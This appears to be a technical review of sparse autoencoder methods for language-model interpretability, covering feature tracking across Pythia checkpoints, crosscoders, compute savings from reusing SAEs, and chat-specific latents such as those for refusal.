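The gaps between checkpoints matter most early in training. Pythia's checkpoints are at powers of two up to step 512, then at steps 1,000 and 2,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most feature directions in Pythia-160M turn sharply around step 1,000 and end up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Part of this turn may be an artefact, since a feature that has barely formed has no well-defined direction. But if the turn is even partly real, warm-starting the step-1,000 SAE from the step-512 SAE gives it many directions that no longer fit.

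Small changes in activations also do not guarantee the same latents, which changed far more than the activations did in Chopra's fine-tuned models.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make tracking harder. They also found that tracking becomes unstable during an early phase of the Stanford GPT-2 Small model's training, when nearly all activations point the same way, so they recommend starting the analysis after that phase. They describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features develop rather than a strict record of each one.

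### Comparison with an SAE trained the usual way

To check the quality of the chain, Xu and colleagues trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint of Pythia-410M. Its total loss, squared error, explained variance and L0 were similar to those of the last SAE in the chain. The chain's SAE converged far faster, which is unsurprising because its latents had already been through dozens of training runs.

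The comparison uses only average scores from one checkpoint of one model. It is good evidence that the chain ends in an SAE of normal quality, but it does not test whether the two SAEs contain the same latents. SAEs with similar scores can have different latents, as happened when Ghilardi and colleagues initialized layer 10's SAE from layer 11's.

### Continuity from the model or from the SAE

If a researcher copied one SAE to every checkpoint without further training, its decoder directions would stay the same however much the language model changed, and a plot of them would show perfect continuity. SAE-Track trains each copy, so its latents can move, and most move a long way over the full series. But the rarest latents get few updates from 15 million tokens per checkpoint, as in the short fine-tune for Mistral-7B's chat version, so they may stay almost where they were.

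Xu and colleagues also tested whether early features use up the SAE's capacity and leave no room for later ones. They ran the chain backwards, starting with the final SAE and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. Features formed in much the same way as in the forward chain, and their directions aligned similarly. They concluded that the convergence reflects the model's own development.

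The reverse chain makes it unlikely that the results depend on training in forward order. But the continuity could still be inherited, because each SAE in the reverse chain also starts from its neighbour's weights. If short training keeps latents near their starting points, it will do so in both directions.

One of their measurements is less exposed to this problem. For each latent in the final SAE, they took the tokens that activated it most (25 in their visualisations) and went back to the model's activations for those same tokens at earlier checkpoints. Their measure is the average similarity within this set minus the average similarity between random activations:

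$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{top tokens of latent } i) - \overline{\text{sim}}(\text{random tokens})$$

If the activations for the chosen tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 at some checkpoint and those for random tokens have 0.3, the measure is 0.4. The final SAE determines which tokens are in the set, and everything else in the measure comes from the language model. A gradual rise in the measure is therefore evidence that the model gradually learns to group these tokens, but it does not show that latent 500 tracked the same feature across checkpoints.

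Two controls that need little compute would test how the inherited weights affect the latents. A researcher could train an SAE for another 15 million tokens on the checkpoint it already fits, and count how many latents change meaning although the model has not changed. The researcher could also warm-start an SAE on a different model of the same size, such as a version of Pythia-160M trained from another random seed. The two models share no training history, so any similarity between the old and new latents beyond what two unrelated SAEs would have must come from the inherited weights. Xu and colleagues report neither test.

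### Independent SAEs at each checkpoint

An SAE trained from random weights inherits nothing from the SAE at the previous checkpoint. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained SAEs this way on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers each and seven checkpoints from step 0 to the final step, 143,000. Latent indices don't correspond between these SAEs, so the researchers matched latents from consecutive checkpoints by correlating their activations on the same 20,000 tokens. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and kept only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a latent with no partner at the next checkpoint as a death, and one with no partner at the previous checkpoint as a birth.

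By this count, latents that respond broadly are much more likely to survive. Among latents active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter could be followed to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

Many of these deaths may be failures of matching. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random seeds. With about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. A lineage from step 1,000 to the end has to survive five matches in a row. If each had a 30% chance of success, the share of survivors would be

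$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.2%, even if nothing in the model changed. The observed 0.6% would need a success rate of only 36% per match. The comparison is rough, because the models, SAEs and matching rules differ, and some latents reappear much more reliably than others. But it shows that a survival rate near zero is compatible with no real deaths at all.

The design of these SAEs probably adds to the randomness. They use TopK, and Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do. Each was trained on 256,000 activations, in 4,000 batches of 64 (an appendix gives half that total), while the first SAE in Xu and colleagues' chain was trained on 300 million. The count of active latents also excludes latents that respond to fewer than 0.5% of tokens. At the end of training, 2,408 of the about 197,000 latents in the four Pythia-160M SAEs met this threshold.

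Stecher and colleagues focused on 51 latents in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M that they could match at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. As controls, they repeated the analysis with other seeds, three for the smaller model and two for the larger, and with SAEs trained for longer. Across seeds, the number of these persistent latents varied by no more than 12%, and at least 70% of them were broad from the start. These controls show that the overall counts are stable, but not that the same latents reappear. Testing that would require matching two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint, where any apparent birth or death is false because the model is the same. Stecher and colleagues do not report this match rate, so the survival figures have no baseline.

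Two SAEs can also partly agree when their individual latents fail to match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents which do not reappear individually still lie in low-dimensional regions that do reappear. The SAEs may cover the same region with different sets of directions. Matching latents one by one would then show several disappearing and others appearing, even if matching whole groups would show no change.

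Evidence from outside the SAEs supports one large die-off of latents. In the last layer that Stecher and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Direct measurements of the residual stream showed that its largest values had dropped sevenfold and its variance was concentrated in far fewer dimensions. An SAE trained with ten times as much data on the final checkpoint still had only 38 active latents, compared with 37 with the original amount of data. The model had evidently changed, although its overall loss kept falling smoothly.

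When SAEs are trained independently, a lineage that lasts through several checkpoints is more trustworthy evidence than one that breaks, because randomness in training can easily break a real lineage but seldom produces a false one that lasts that long. In SAE-Track, each SAE inherits weights from the previous one, which makes latents more likely to survive, so a latent that clearly changes is better evidence than one that stays the same.

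### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary, because it trains on all the checkpoints together. Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, including every public one before step 10,000, and trained on the middle layer of each model. Each checkpoint $t$ has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one set of latent activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}^t\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^t$$

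Here $x_t$ is the activation that checkpoint $t$ produces for the same token. If a feature is missing at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty pushes the latent's decoder vector for that checkpoint towards zero, so the length of that vector, the decoder norm, is a measure of the feature's strength. If latent 500 has a norm of 0.02 at step 512, 0.4 at step 2,000 and 1.0 at step 20,000, the feature formed after step 512 and kept growing.

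If the shared activation alone decided whether a latent was active, the latent would be active at every checkpoint or at none. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Learning to Read Out* for a similar crosscoder, trained on the weights that turn a model's last activation into token predictions. To avoid it, both groups multiply the activation by the decoder norm at each checkpoint and compare the result with a threshold, so a latent can be inactive early in training and active later.

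Sharing a dictionary across checkpoints had little effect on reconstruction. Ge and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint with the same settings and found L0 and explained variance similar to the crosscoder's. They also checked the decoder norms by training simple classifiers to predict, from one checkpoint's activations alone, whether a given latent would be active. The classifiers' errors fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so a checkpoint's own activations do tend to represent a feature when its decoder norm there is large.

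Crosscoders can still split one feature into several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all respond to repeated text, each present during a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more latents. A researcher who looked only at the decoder norms would count three features appearing and at least two disappearing, even though almost exactly one latent represented the concept at most of the later checkpoints. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to latents that are active very often.

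The other drawback is size. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents, and with 32 encoders and decoders for activations of 768 entries it has

$$2 \times 32 \times 98{,}304 \times 768 \approx 4.8 \text{ billion}$$

weights, about 30 times as many as the language model. Adding a checkpoint later would also mean training the crosscoder again or extending it, whereas SAE-Track needs only one more short run.

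*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reduced the computation needed by comparing only two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where a model's grammatical ability or activations changed markedly. It studied Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. Training a crosscoder for three checkpoints took roughly 12 hours on one GPU. Its reconstructions usually raised the models' loss by less than 0.2, but the increase reached about 0.35, and more latents were dead, when the checkpoints were far apart in training.

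They also measured what each latent does for a task. They estimated how much removing it at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, and divided each effect by the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{effect at checkpoint } c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{effect at checkpoint } c'|}$$

In Pythia-1B, a latent for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 of its influence at the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, so almost all its influence came at the last checkpoint. A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. That feature may well have been present at the middle checkpoint but had little effect on the verb there. Dating a feature's arrival by its decoder norm can therefore give a different result from dating it by its effect on a task.

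A crosscoder aligns the checkpoints within one training run, but a second run with another seed might still yield different latents. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on Pythia models trained from other seeds and saw the same overall pattern of development. This is stronger evidence for the overall pattern than for the history of any single latent.

### One latent with three histories

Suppose latent 500 responds to the names of months during the first half of training. The model then stops representing months separately from other dates and starts using the same direction for legal citations.

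With SAE-Track, latent 500 would persist and its meaning would appear to shift. It would respond to citations even without further training, because its direction now represents them. With independently trained SAEs, one latent would seem to disappear and another to appear, since a latent for months and one for citations are active on different tokens and their correlation would be close to zero. A crosscoder would probably use two latents, one whose decoder norm falls at the midpoint and one whose norm rises. The old latent's early direction and the new one's late direction would be nearly parallel, so a researcher who compared them could discover that the model had reused the direction.

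The methods differ because they define a latent's identity differently. In SAE-Track it depends on descent from earlier weights, and in the other two on which inputs activate the latent. Other events would separate them in other ways:

| Event in the model | SAE-Track | Independent SAEs | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction switches from months to citations | One latent shifts | A death and a birth | One latent fades, another grows |
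| Months move to a new direction | The latent follows a slow move but may lose the feature in an abrupt one | The latent survives | One latent, with a turning decoder |
| Nothing changes | The latent survives | The latent survives, or appears to die | The latent survives, or splits in a large dictionary |

A shift in SAE-Track could also come from the SAE alone, if further training moved latent 500 from one feature to another while the model kept both unchanged. Two native SAEs, one trained before the midpoint and one after, would help distinguish the two cases. If the model reused the direction, the earlier SAE should have a latent for months and the later one a latent for citations, both pointing in roughly the same direction as latent 500. A missing latent would be only weak evidence against reuse, because a native SAE can fail to find a feature the model has.

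## How much compute does reuse save?

Fine-tuning an existing SAE for one chat model took about 1/160 of the compute needed to train a native one. Reported savings are between 25% and 54% for a set of SAEs covering every layer of a model, because some of the SAEs still need full training. Among sets of SAEs, only those that follow a model through its training checkpoints save more than 90%. Most of these figures probably overstate the savings, because they compare a short reused run with a long native run that nobody tried to shorten.

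### Running the model and training the SAE

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model on one token takes about two operations for each weight, one to multiply and one to add. Training an SAE takes about six per weight. Two compute the output, two compute how each weight should change, and two pass the error signal back to the previous layer. For $N$ training tokens, the cost is

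$$C = N\,(2\,W_{\text{model}} + 6\,W_{\text{SAE}})$$

where $W_{\text{model}}$ counts only the weights up to the layer that the SAE reads, since the model can stop there.

The Mistral-7B experiment in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, the July 2024 test, used layer 16 of 32. About half of the model's 7 billion weights come before that point. An SAE with 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion weights, so each token costs

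$$2 \times 3.5\times10^{9} + 6 \times 1.07\times10^{9} \approx 1.34\times10^{10}$$

operations. Training the native SAE on 800 million tokens therefore took about $1.1\times10^{19}$ operations, and fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million took about $7\times10^{16}$. Both runs cost the same per token, so the factor of 160 is simply the ratio of the token counts. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 30 hours for the native SAE and 11 minutes for the reused one.

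Six operations per SAE weight is a slight overestimate. The encoder has no trainable layer before it, so it doesn't need to pass an error signal back, which lowers the average to five. The totals in *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi et al.) match this lower figure. The formula also counts multiplications for inactive latents, which programs called sparse kernels can skip. McDougall and colleagues used these kernels for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that cover several layers at once, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) reports that effective compute then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Both corrections lower the compute estimate for native and reused SAEs alike.

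The time saved on the Mistral SAE was probably less than 160-fold, because the fine-tune used much smaller batches, which modern processors handle less efficiently.

Researchers can store activations on disk instead of training on them as the model produces them. One Mistral-7B activation has 4,096 entries and takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. The native run's 800 million activations would fill about 6.6 terabytes, and the fine-tune's 5 million about 41 gigabytes. Storing activations from all 32 layers for the native run would take 210 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2024) stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20,000 terabytes) for the original Gemma Scope. The whole suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers.

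### Evaluation and labelling

A reused SAE needs the same evaluation as a native one. Measuring loss recovered takes three complete runs of the language model. For Mistral-7B, three runs on a million tokens, the size of the test set in *Group-SAE*, would take about $4\times10^{16}$ operations, more than half the compute used for the fine-tune.

Labelling takes even more compute. *Group-SAE* recorded each SAE's latents on 10 million tokens to find examples that activate them, then showed a language model 20 examples of 32 tokens each, or 640 tokens per latent. To label all 131,072 latents of the Mistral SAE this way, the labelling model would have to read about 84 million tokens, not counting the instructions or any test of the labels. The table assumes a labelling model with 70 billion weights.

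| Step | Native SAE | Reused SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Run Mistral-7B to layer 16 | $5.6\times10^{18}$ | $3.5\times10^{16}$ |
| Train the SAE | $5.2\times10^{18}$ | $3.2\times10^{16}$ |
| Evaluate on 1 million tokens | $4\times10^{16}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ |
| Record latents on 10 million tokens | $8\times10^{16}$ | $8\times10^{16}$ |
| Label every latent | $1.2\times10^{19}$ | $1.2\times10^{19}$ |

Reuse gives a saving of about 57-fold across the first four rows combined, but less than twofold when labels are included. Few researchers label every latent of an SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues note that doing so can cost thousands of dollars, and they labelled only a small sample. A reused SAE could keep the donor's labels, but only for latents whose meaning hasn't changed. Frozen reuse avoids the work in the first two rows, so it requires only evaluation and any new labels.

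### Warm starts for every second layer

A researcher who wants an SAE for every layer needs donors before any warm start can begin. In their 2024 study of Pythia-160M, Ghilardi and colleagues propose training every second layer's SAE in full and starting the others from a neighbour. If a warm start needs a fraction $r$ of the full number of tokens, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}r}{1} = \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

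It can never exceed 50%, even if warm starts need no training at all.

Training twelve native SAEs on one billion tokens each would take 12 billion tokens. The proposal trains six native SAEs, which takes 6 billion tokens, and warm-starts the other six. If each warm start takes 100 million tokens, the total is 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. If each takes 500 million, the total is 9 billion, a saving of 25%.

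The main text instead reports that forward warm starts reduce training steps by 42% and backward ones by 46%. It cites the appendix for details, but the appendix contains only the calculation above. A 46% saving would mean an average of 80 million tokens per warm start, which is less than the smallest amount for which the study reports results.

The 50% limit comes from this particular plan. Each donor has two neighbours, and the study tested warm starts in both directions. A researcher could train layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 in full and start the SAEs on either side from them. That would cover all 12 layers with 4 native SAEs and 8 warm starts:

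$$4 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.1 = 4.8 \text{ billion tokens}$$

This saves 60% and uses only kinds of transfer that the study tested. Starting each new SAE from the previous warm-started one would save more than 80%. But every donor in the study was a native SAE, so it is unknown whether errors would build up from one SAE to the next.

These percentages are savings in tokens, and the saving in operations may be smaller. Suppose the researcher runs Pythia-160M once on the billion tokens and shares the activations among all 12 SAEs. The donor SAEs need the full billion, so this run takes the same compute whether or not the other SAEs stop early. If each token takes two operations per model weight and six per SAE weight, the savings of 45% and 25% fall to about 36% and 20%.

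### One SAE for several layers

*Group-SAE* includes this shared run in its calculation. If $A$ is the cost of producing the activations, $T$ the cost of training one SAE and $L$ the number of layers, a full set of native SAEs costs $A + LT$. Using $G$ groups costs $A + GT$, so the saving is

$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

The formula leaves out the compute needed to measure the angles between layers. Ghilardi and colleagues measured them on 10 million tokens of activations they already needed for training. The table gives their totals in units of $10^{18}$ operations. The last column adds a correction for the last layer.

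| Model | SAE per layer | Group SAEs | Published saving | With last layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 48% |

The correction is needed because the two totals seem to cover different numbers of layers. If the native sets contain one SAE for every layer (12, 24 and 16 SAEs), the published figures fit five operations per SAE weight in all three models. The groups exclude the last layer, which needs its own SAE. Adding the compute for that SAE to the group totals gives the lower savings.

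Unlike warm starts, grouping also reduces the number of latents to label. On Pythia-160M, it requires seven dictionaries (six group SAEs and one for the last layer) instead of twelve. For a researcher who plans to label most latents, this could matter more than the saving in training compute. However, group SAEs reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than a full set does.

### A series of checkpoints

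The largest savings come from SAE-Track, in which a single native SAE starts a long chain. If each later SAE uses a twentieth of the first one's tokens, the total for all 154 public checkpoints of a Pythia model is

$$1 + \frac{153}{20} \approx 8.7$$

full training runs instead of 154, a saving of about 94%.

The worked example from Xu and colleagues used even less compute because it skipped many of the later checkpoints. Training its 57 SAEs took 1.1 billion tokens in total, equal to about 3.7 full runs of 300 million tokens each.

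Saving tokens also saves model runs here, because each checkpoint has different weights and has to process the text itself, whereas two layers of the same model can share one run. Training 57 native SAEs on 300 million tokens each would require the model to process 17.1 billion tokens.

### The donor's cost

Each method's saving depends on whether the calculation includes the donor and whether it compares SAEs of equal quality.

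| Method | Saving | Donor's training | Equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tune on Mistral-7B | 160-fold | Left out | No |
| Warm starts for every second layer | 25% to 45% | Included | No |
| Group SAEs | 42.5% to 53.7% | No donor | No |
| Stitched start from a smaller model | 30% to 50% | Left out | Yes |
| Chain of checkpoints | 94% | Included | No |

Leaving out the donor SAE's training tokens is reasonable when someone else has already published it. If one group has to train both SAEs for Mistral-7B, reuse takes 805 million tokens instead of 1.6 billion, a saving of 50%. The saving grows as more models share the donor. If one base SAE were fine-tuned on 5 million tokens for each of ten chat models, the saving would be 90%.

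The donor matters even more in stitching, which maps a smaller model's SAE onto a larger model. Chen and colleagues estimate $8.2\times10^{16}$ operations for an SAE on Pythia-70M and $1.2\times10^{17}$ for one on Pythia-160M. They say both runs used 4 billion tokens, but the operation counts are consistent with about half a billion. The ratio between the two counts is plausible either way, because the smaller model's activations have two-thirds as many entries.

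Suppose stitching halves the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE, the best reported result. Training the donor and the stitched SAE then takes $1.42\times10^{17}$ operations, 18% more than training the larger model's SAE alone from random weights. Stitching therefore saves compute only if the donor already exists or the researcher wants SAEs for both models. In the second case, total compute falls by about 30%.

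### Stopping the native SAE early

Training of a native SAE could also stop early, since the last part adds little. In the 2024 layer experiments, stopping all 12 native SAEs at 500 million tokens would have saved 50% of the compute without any reuse, though the loss in quality is unknown. That is more than either saving reported in the appendix of Ghilardi and colleagues.

If native SAEs were good enough after 500 million tokens, they could also serve as donors then. Training six donors for 500 million tokens each and six warm starts for 100 million each would take 3.6 billion tokens, compared with 6 billion for 12 native SAEs trained for 500 million each. The saving would be 40% instead of 45%. If each warm start also needed 500 million tokens, there would be no saving.

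Chen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how slowly the error falls. They trained SAEs of several widths on Pythia-160M from random weights and fitted a curve to the lowest squared error at each budget:

$$\text{error} \propto C^{-0.16}$$

On this curve, halving the computation raises the error by only 12%, and cutting the computation to a tenth raises the error by 45%. The fit is approximate and combines SAEs of different widths, so the curve for one SAE could flatten sooner.

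For Mistral-7B, the fine-tuned SAE's squared error was about 13% above the native SAE's final value. If the native SAE followed the same curve, it would have reached that level after roughly 380 million tokens, which lowers the factor of 160 to about 75. The factor would be lower still if the native SAE's curve flattened sooner. This is a rough estimate because the curve comes from a much smaller model and the two Mistral SAEs also differed in L0. Finding the true factor would require a native run with regular measurements.

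### Operations needed for equal quality

A fairer comparison fixes a quality level $q$ and asks how many operations each method needs to reach it:

$$\text{saving}(q) = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{reused}}(q)}{C_{\text{native}}(q)}$$

Training can stop as soon as each SAE reaches $q$, so unnecessary training of one SAE isn't counted as a saving for the other. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that stitched SAEs saved 30% to 50%. The comparison assumes that the activations are already stored. If the larger model has to produce them during training, an SAE that reaches $q$ sooner also needs fewer model runs.

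Counting operations also accounts for differences in compute per token. Learning the maps took 200 million tokens, but the maps are so small that this added only about 1% to the operations for the larger model's SAE. This fixed amount of compute is a larger share of the total for narrow SAEs, and Chen and colleagues found that at the smallest sizes, stitching could take more compute than training from random weights.

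The compute saved by reuse can vary widely with the level of explained variance at which the SAEs are compared. As an invented example, suppose a native SAE explains 65% of the variance after 100 million tokens and 69% after 800 million, while a warm-started SAE reaches the same levels after 5 million and 400 million. If both use the same compute per token, reuse cuts compute by a factor of 20 at 65% but only by a factor of 2 at 69%. Comparing the warm start's shortest run with the native SAE's longest would give a factor of 160, but the first SAE would explain 65% of the variance and the second 69%.

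The stitched SAEs' advantage also seems to shrink at higher quality. They started with lower error, but in both pairs of models their fitted error fell more slowly with compute than that of native SAEs trained from random weights. For GPT-2 Medium, the exponents were 0.10 for the stitched SAEs and 0.15 for the native ones.

Researchers studying reuse could report such comparisons with little extra work. Training already computes the reconstruction error on every batch, so they only need to save it, along with L0, for both the native and the reused SAE.

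## Which features does a reused SAE miss?

A base SAE is most likely to miss features that are rare in its training text, and some of those are important in a chat model. One comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found 134 latents, out of about 74,000, that were almost exclusive to the chat model. Several of them respond to requests that the model should refuse. In a smaller model, whether an SAE captured refusal depended more on its training text than on which version of the model it was trained on. The missing features are hard to count exactly because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts also lack many of each other's latents.

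### The effect of a rare feature on average scores

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance on those tokens. If an SAE has no latent for it, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises by

$$0.0001 \times 0.20 = 0.00002$$

or 0.002 percentage points. Base SAEs usually trail native ones by five to ten points on chat models, so nobody would notice. A gap of five points could come from 2,500 missing features of this kind. It could also come from slightly worse reconstruction of common features, with none missing at all.

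The average loss similarly hides rare features, as in the earlier example of a refusal decided at a single token. Small test sets make the problem worse, since a feature that fires about once every 10,000 tokens would appear only about five times in a sample of 50,000.

The same arithmetic also affects which features an SAE learns. Training minimises the average error, and a latent reduces that error by roughly the frequency of its feature multiplied by the variance the feature explains when it appears. A feature that explains only 5% of the variance but appears on one token in 1,000 reduces the error by 0.005 percentage points, two and a half times as much as the rarer one. With a limited number of latents, the SAE will tend to learn the more common feature first, even if the rare one matters more to the researcher.

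### Crosscoders for a base and chat pair

To find features that a base SAE may lack, one can compare the two models latent by latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this with a crosscoder, the design that Ge and colleagues applied to training checkpoints. Here each latent has one decoder vector for the base model and one for the chat model, and a score compares their lengths:

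$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

If the chat vector has length 1.0 and the base vector has length 0.1, the result is 0.95. Minder and colleagues label a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only at 0.1 or below. A chat-only latent's base vector can therefore be up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

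Researchers trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million tokens each of web pages and conversations. With the usual sparsity penalty, 3,176 latents were classified as chat-only. About two-thirds of these represented something that the base model also contains, although earlier work had suggested that such latents are concepts introduced by chat training.

### Why the usual penalty mislabels shared latents

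For each active latent, the penalty is its activation multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths:

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This can produce a false chat-only latent in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. It affects features that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. In a simplified case with one token and an activation of 1, let $s$ be the feature's true strength in one model and $a$ the length of that model's decoder vector. Training then minimises

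$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

which gives $a = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a strength of 5 in the chat model gives a decoder length of 4, while a strength of 0.8 in the base model gives a length of zero. The base model has the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In the second case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature between two latents. Suppose a shared latent has an activation of 3 and decoder vectors of length 1 for both models. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, each with an activation of 3, one with only the base model's decoder vector and the other with only the chat model's. The reconstructions are identical and the penalty is still 3 + 3 = 6, so training does not favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the two separate latents,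 a researcher who looks at the decoder lengths would count one feature as lost and another as gained.

### The latent-scaling test and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

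The ratio $\nu_j$ is near 0 if the base model lacks the direction on the tokens where the latent is active, and near 1 if it has the direction as strongly as the chat model. If the latent is active on 100 tokens and the base model has the direction at full strength on 60 of them, the ratio is about 0.6. The direction is also fitted separately to the base model's reconstruction error, which would contain the feature if shrinkage had occurred, and to its reconstruction, which would contain the feature if decoupling had occurred.

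The proposed remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a whole batch, here an average of 100 per token. It doesn't penalize decoder lengths, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because a split feature uses two of the kept activations instead of one.

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. The table gives the number of latents that appear specific to the fine-tuned model based on their decoder lengths, and the share of those that are false (ratio above 0.6).

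| Fine-tuned model | Usual penalty | False | BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, then medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, then more reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The 134 latents for Gemma are probably an undercount. Among the 3,176 latents with the largest length difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 had both of the separate ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under the usual penalty. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0. A version without this bias marked more latents as chat-only, but no more of them passed the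 scaling test.

The last two rows compare one fine-tuned model with another, so they measure what a further round of specialised training adds. The zeros suggest that this training added few new features common enough to detect. It may still have added rare ones, which a crosscoder can miss because it too is trained to reduce an average error.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of Gemma's 134 latents in detail.

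| Subject | Latents | Respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5 | Harmful requests, sensitive topics, stereotypes, a refusal the model has just given |
| Errors and gaps | 4 | False statements by the user, missing details, information the model cannot access |
| Form of the answer | 4 | Requests to rewrite, to summarise, for more detail or for a certain length |
| Other | 2 | Questions about the model's own experiences, jokes |

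The distinctions are fairly fine. For example, the latent for inaccessible information is strongly active when a user asks for the current price of gold, but inactive when the user asks what determines the price. These concepts are clearly useful in a conversation but have few uses in ordinary web text, so a base SAE might plausibly miss them.

About 40% of the 134 latents are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the turns of a conversation. These tokens carry much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, but kept the chat model's own activations on the special tokens. The predictions were at least as close to the chat model's normal ones as when they instead added the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked latents on every token. A base SAE trained on plain web pages could not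 have learned what the special tokens represent in a chat model.

The crosscoder itself misses a lot. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference in predictions than the part it reconstructed. In the first few tokens, the reconstructed part mattered much more. So a feature's absence from the list of 134 is weak evidence that the base model already had it.

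A latent on the list can also have a counterpart in a base SAE, because the scaling test examines only the tokens where the latent is active in the crosscoder. If the base model uses the same direction on other tokens, a base SAE may well have a latent for it. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, 109 chat-only latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a base-only latent, and in 60% of these pairs the two latents were active mostly on different text. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in new places. Comparing the 134 chat directions with the latents of a base SAE for the same layer would give a better count of the features the base SAE lacks.

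### Refusal and the SAE's training text

Refusal is a useful test because researchers can find its direction without an SAE. Both of the studies below use a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024), which subtracts a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones:

$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

Arditi and colleagues found a direction in a chat model's activations that makes the model refuse more when added and less when removed. A good SAE should be able to reconstruct this direction from a few relevant latents.

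Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* that the features a reused SAE misses depend on its training data. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, one using the Pile and the other using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They put the chat model's turn markers around the Pile documents too, so that both SAEs were trained on text containing them.

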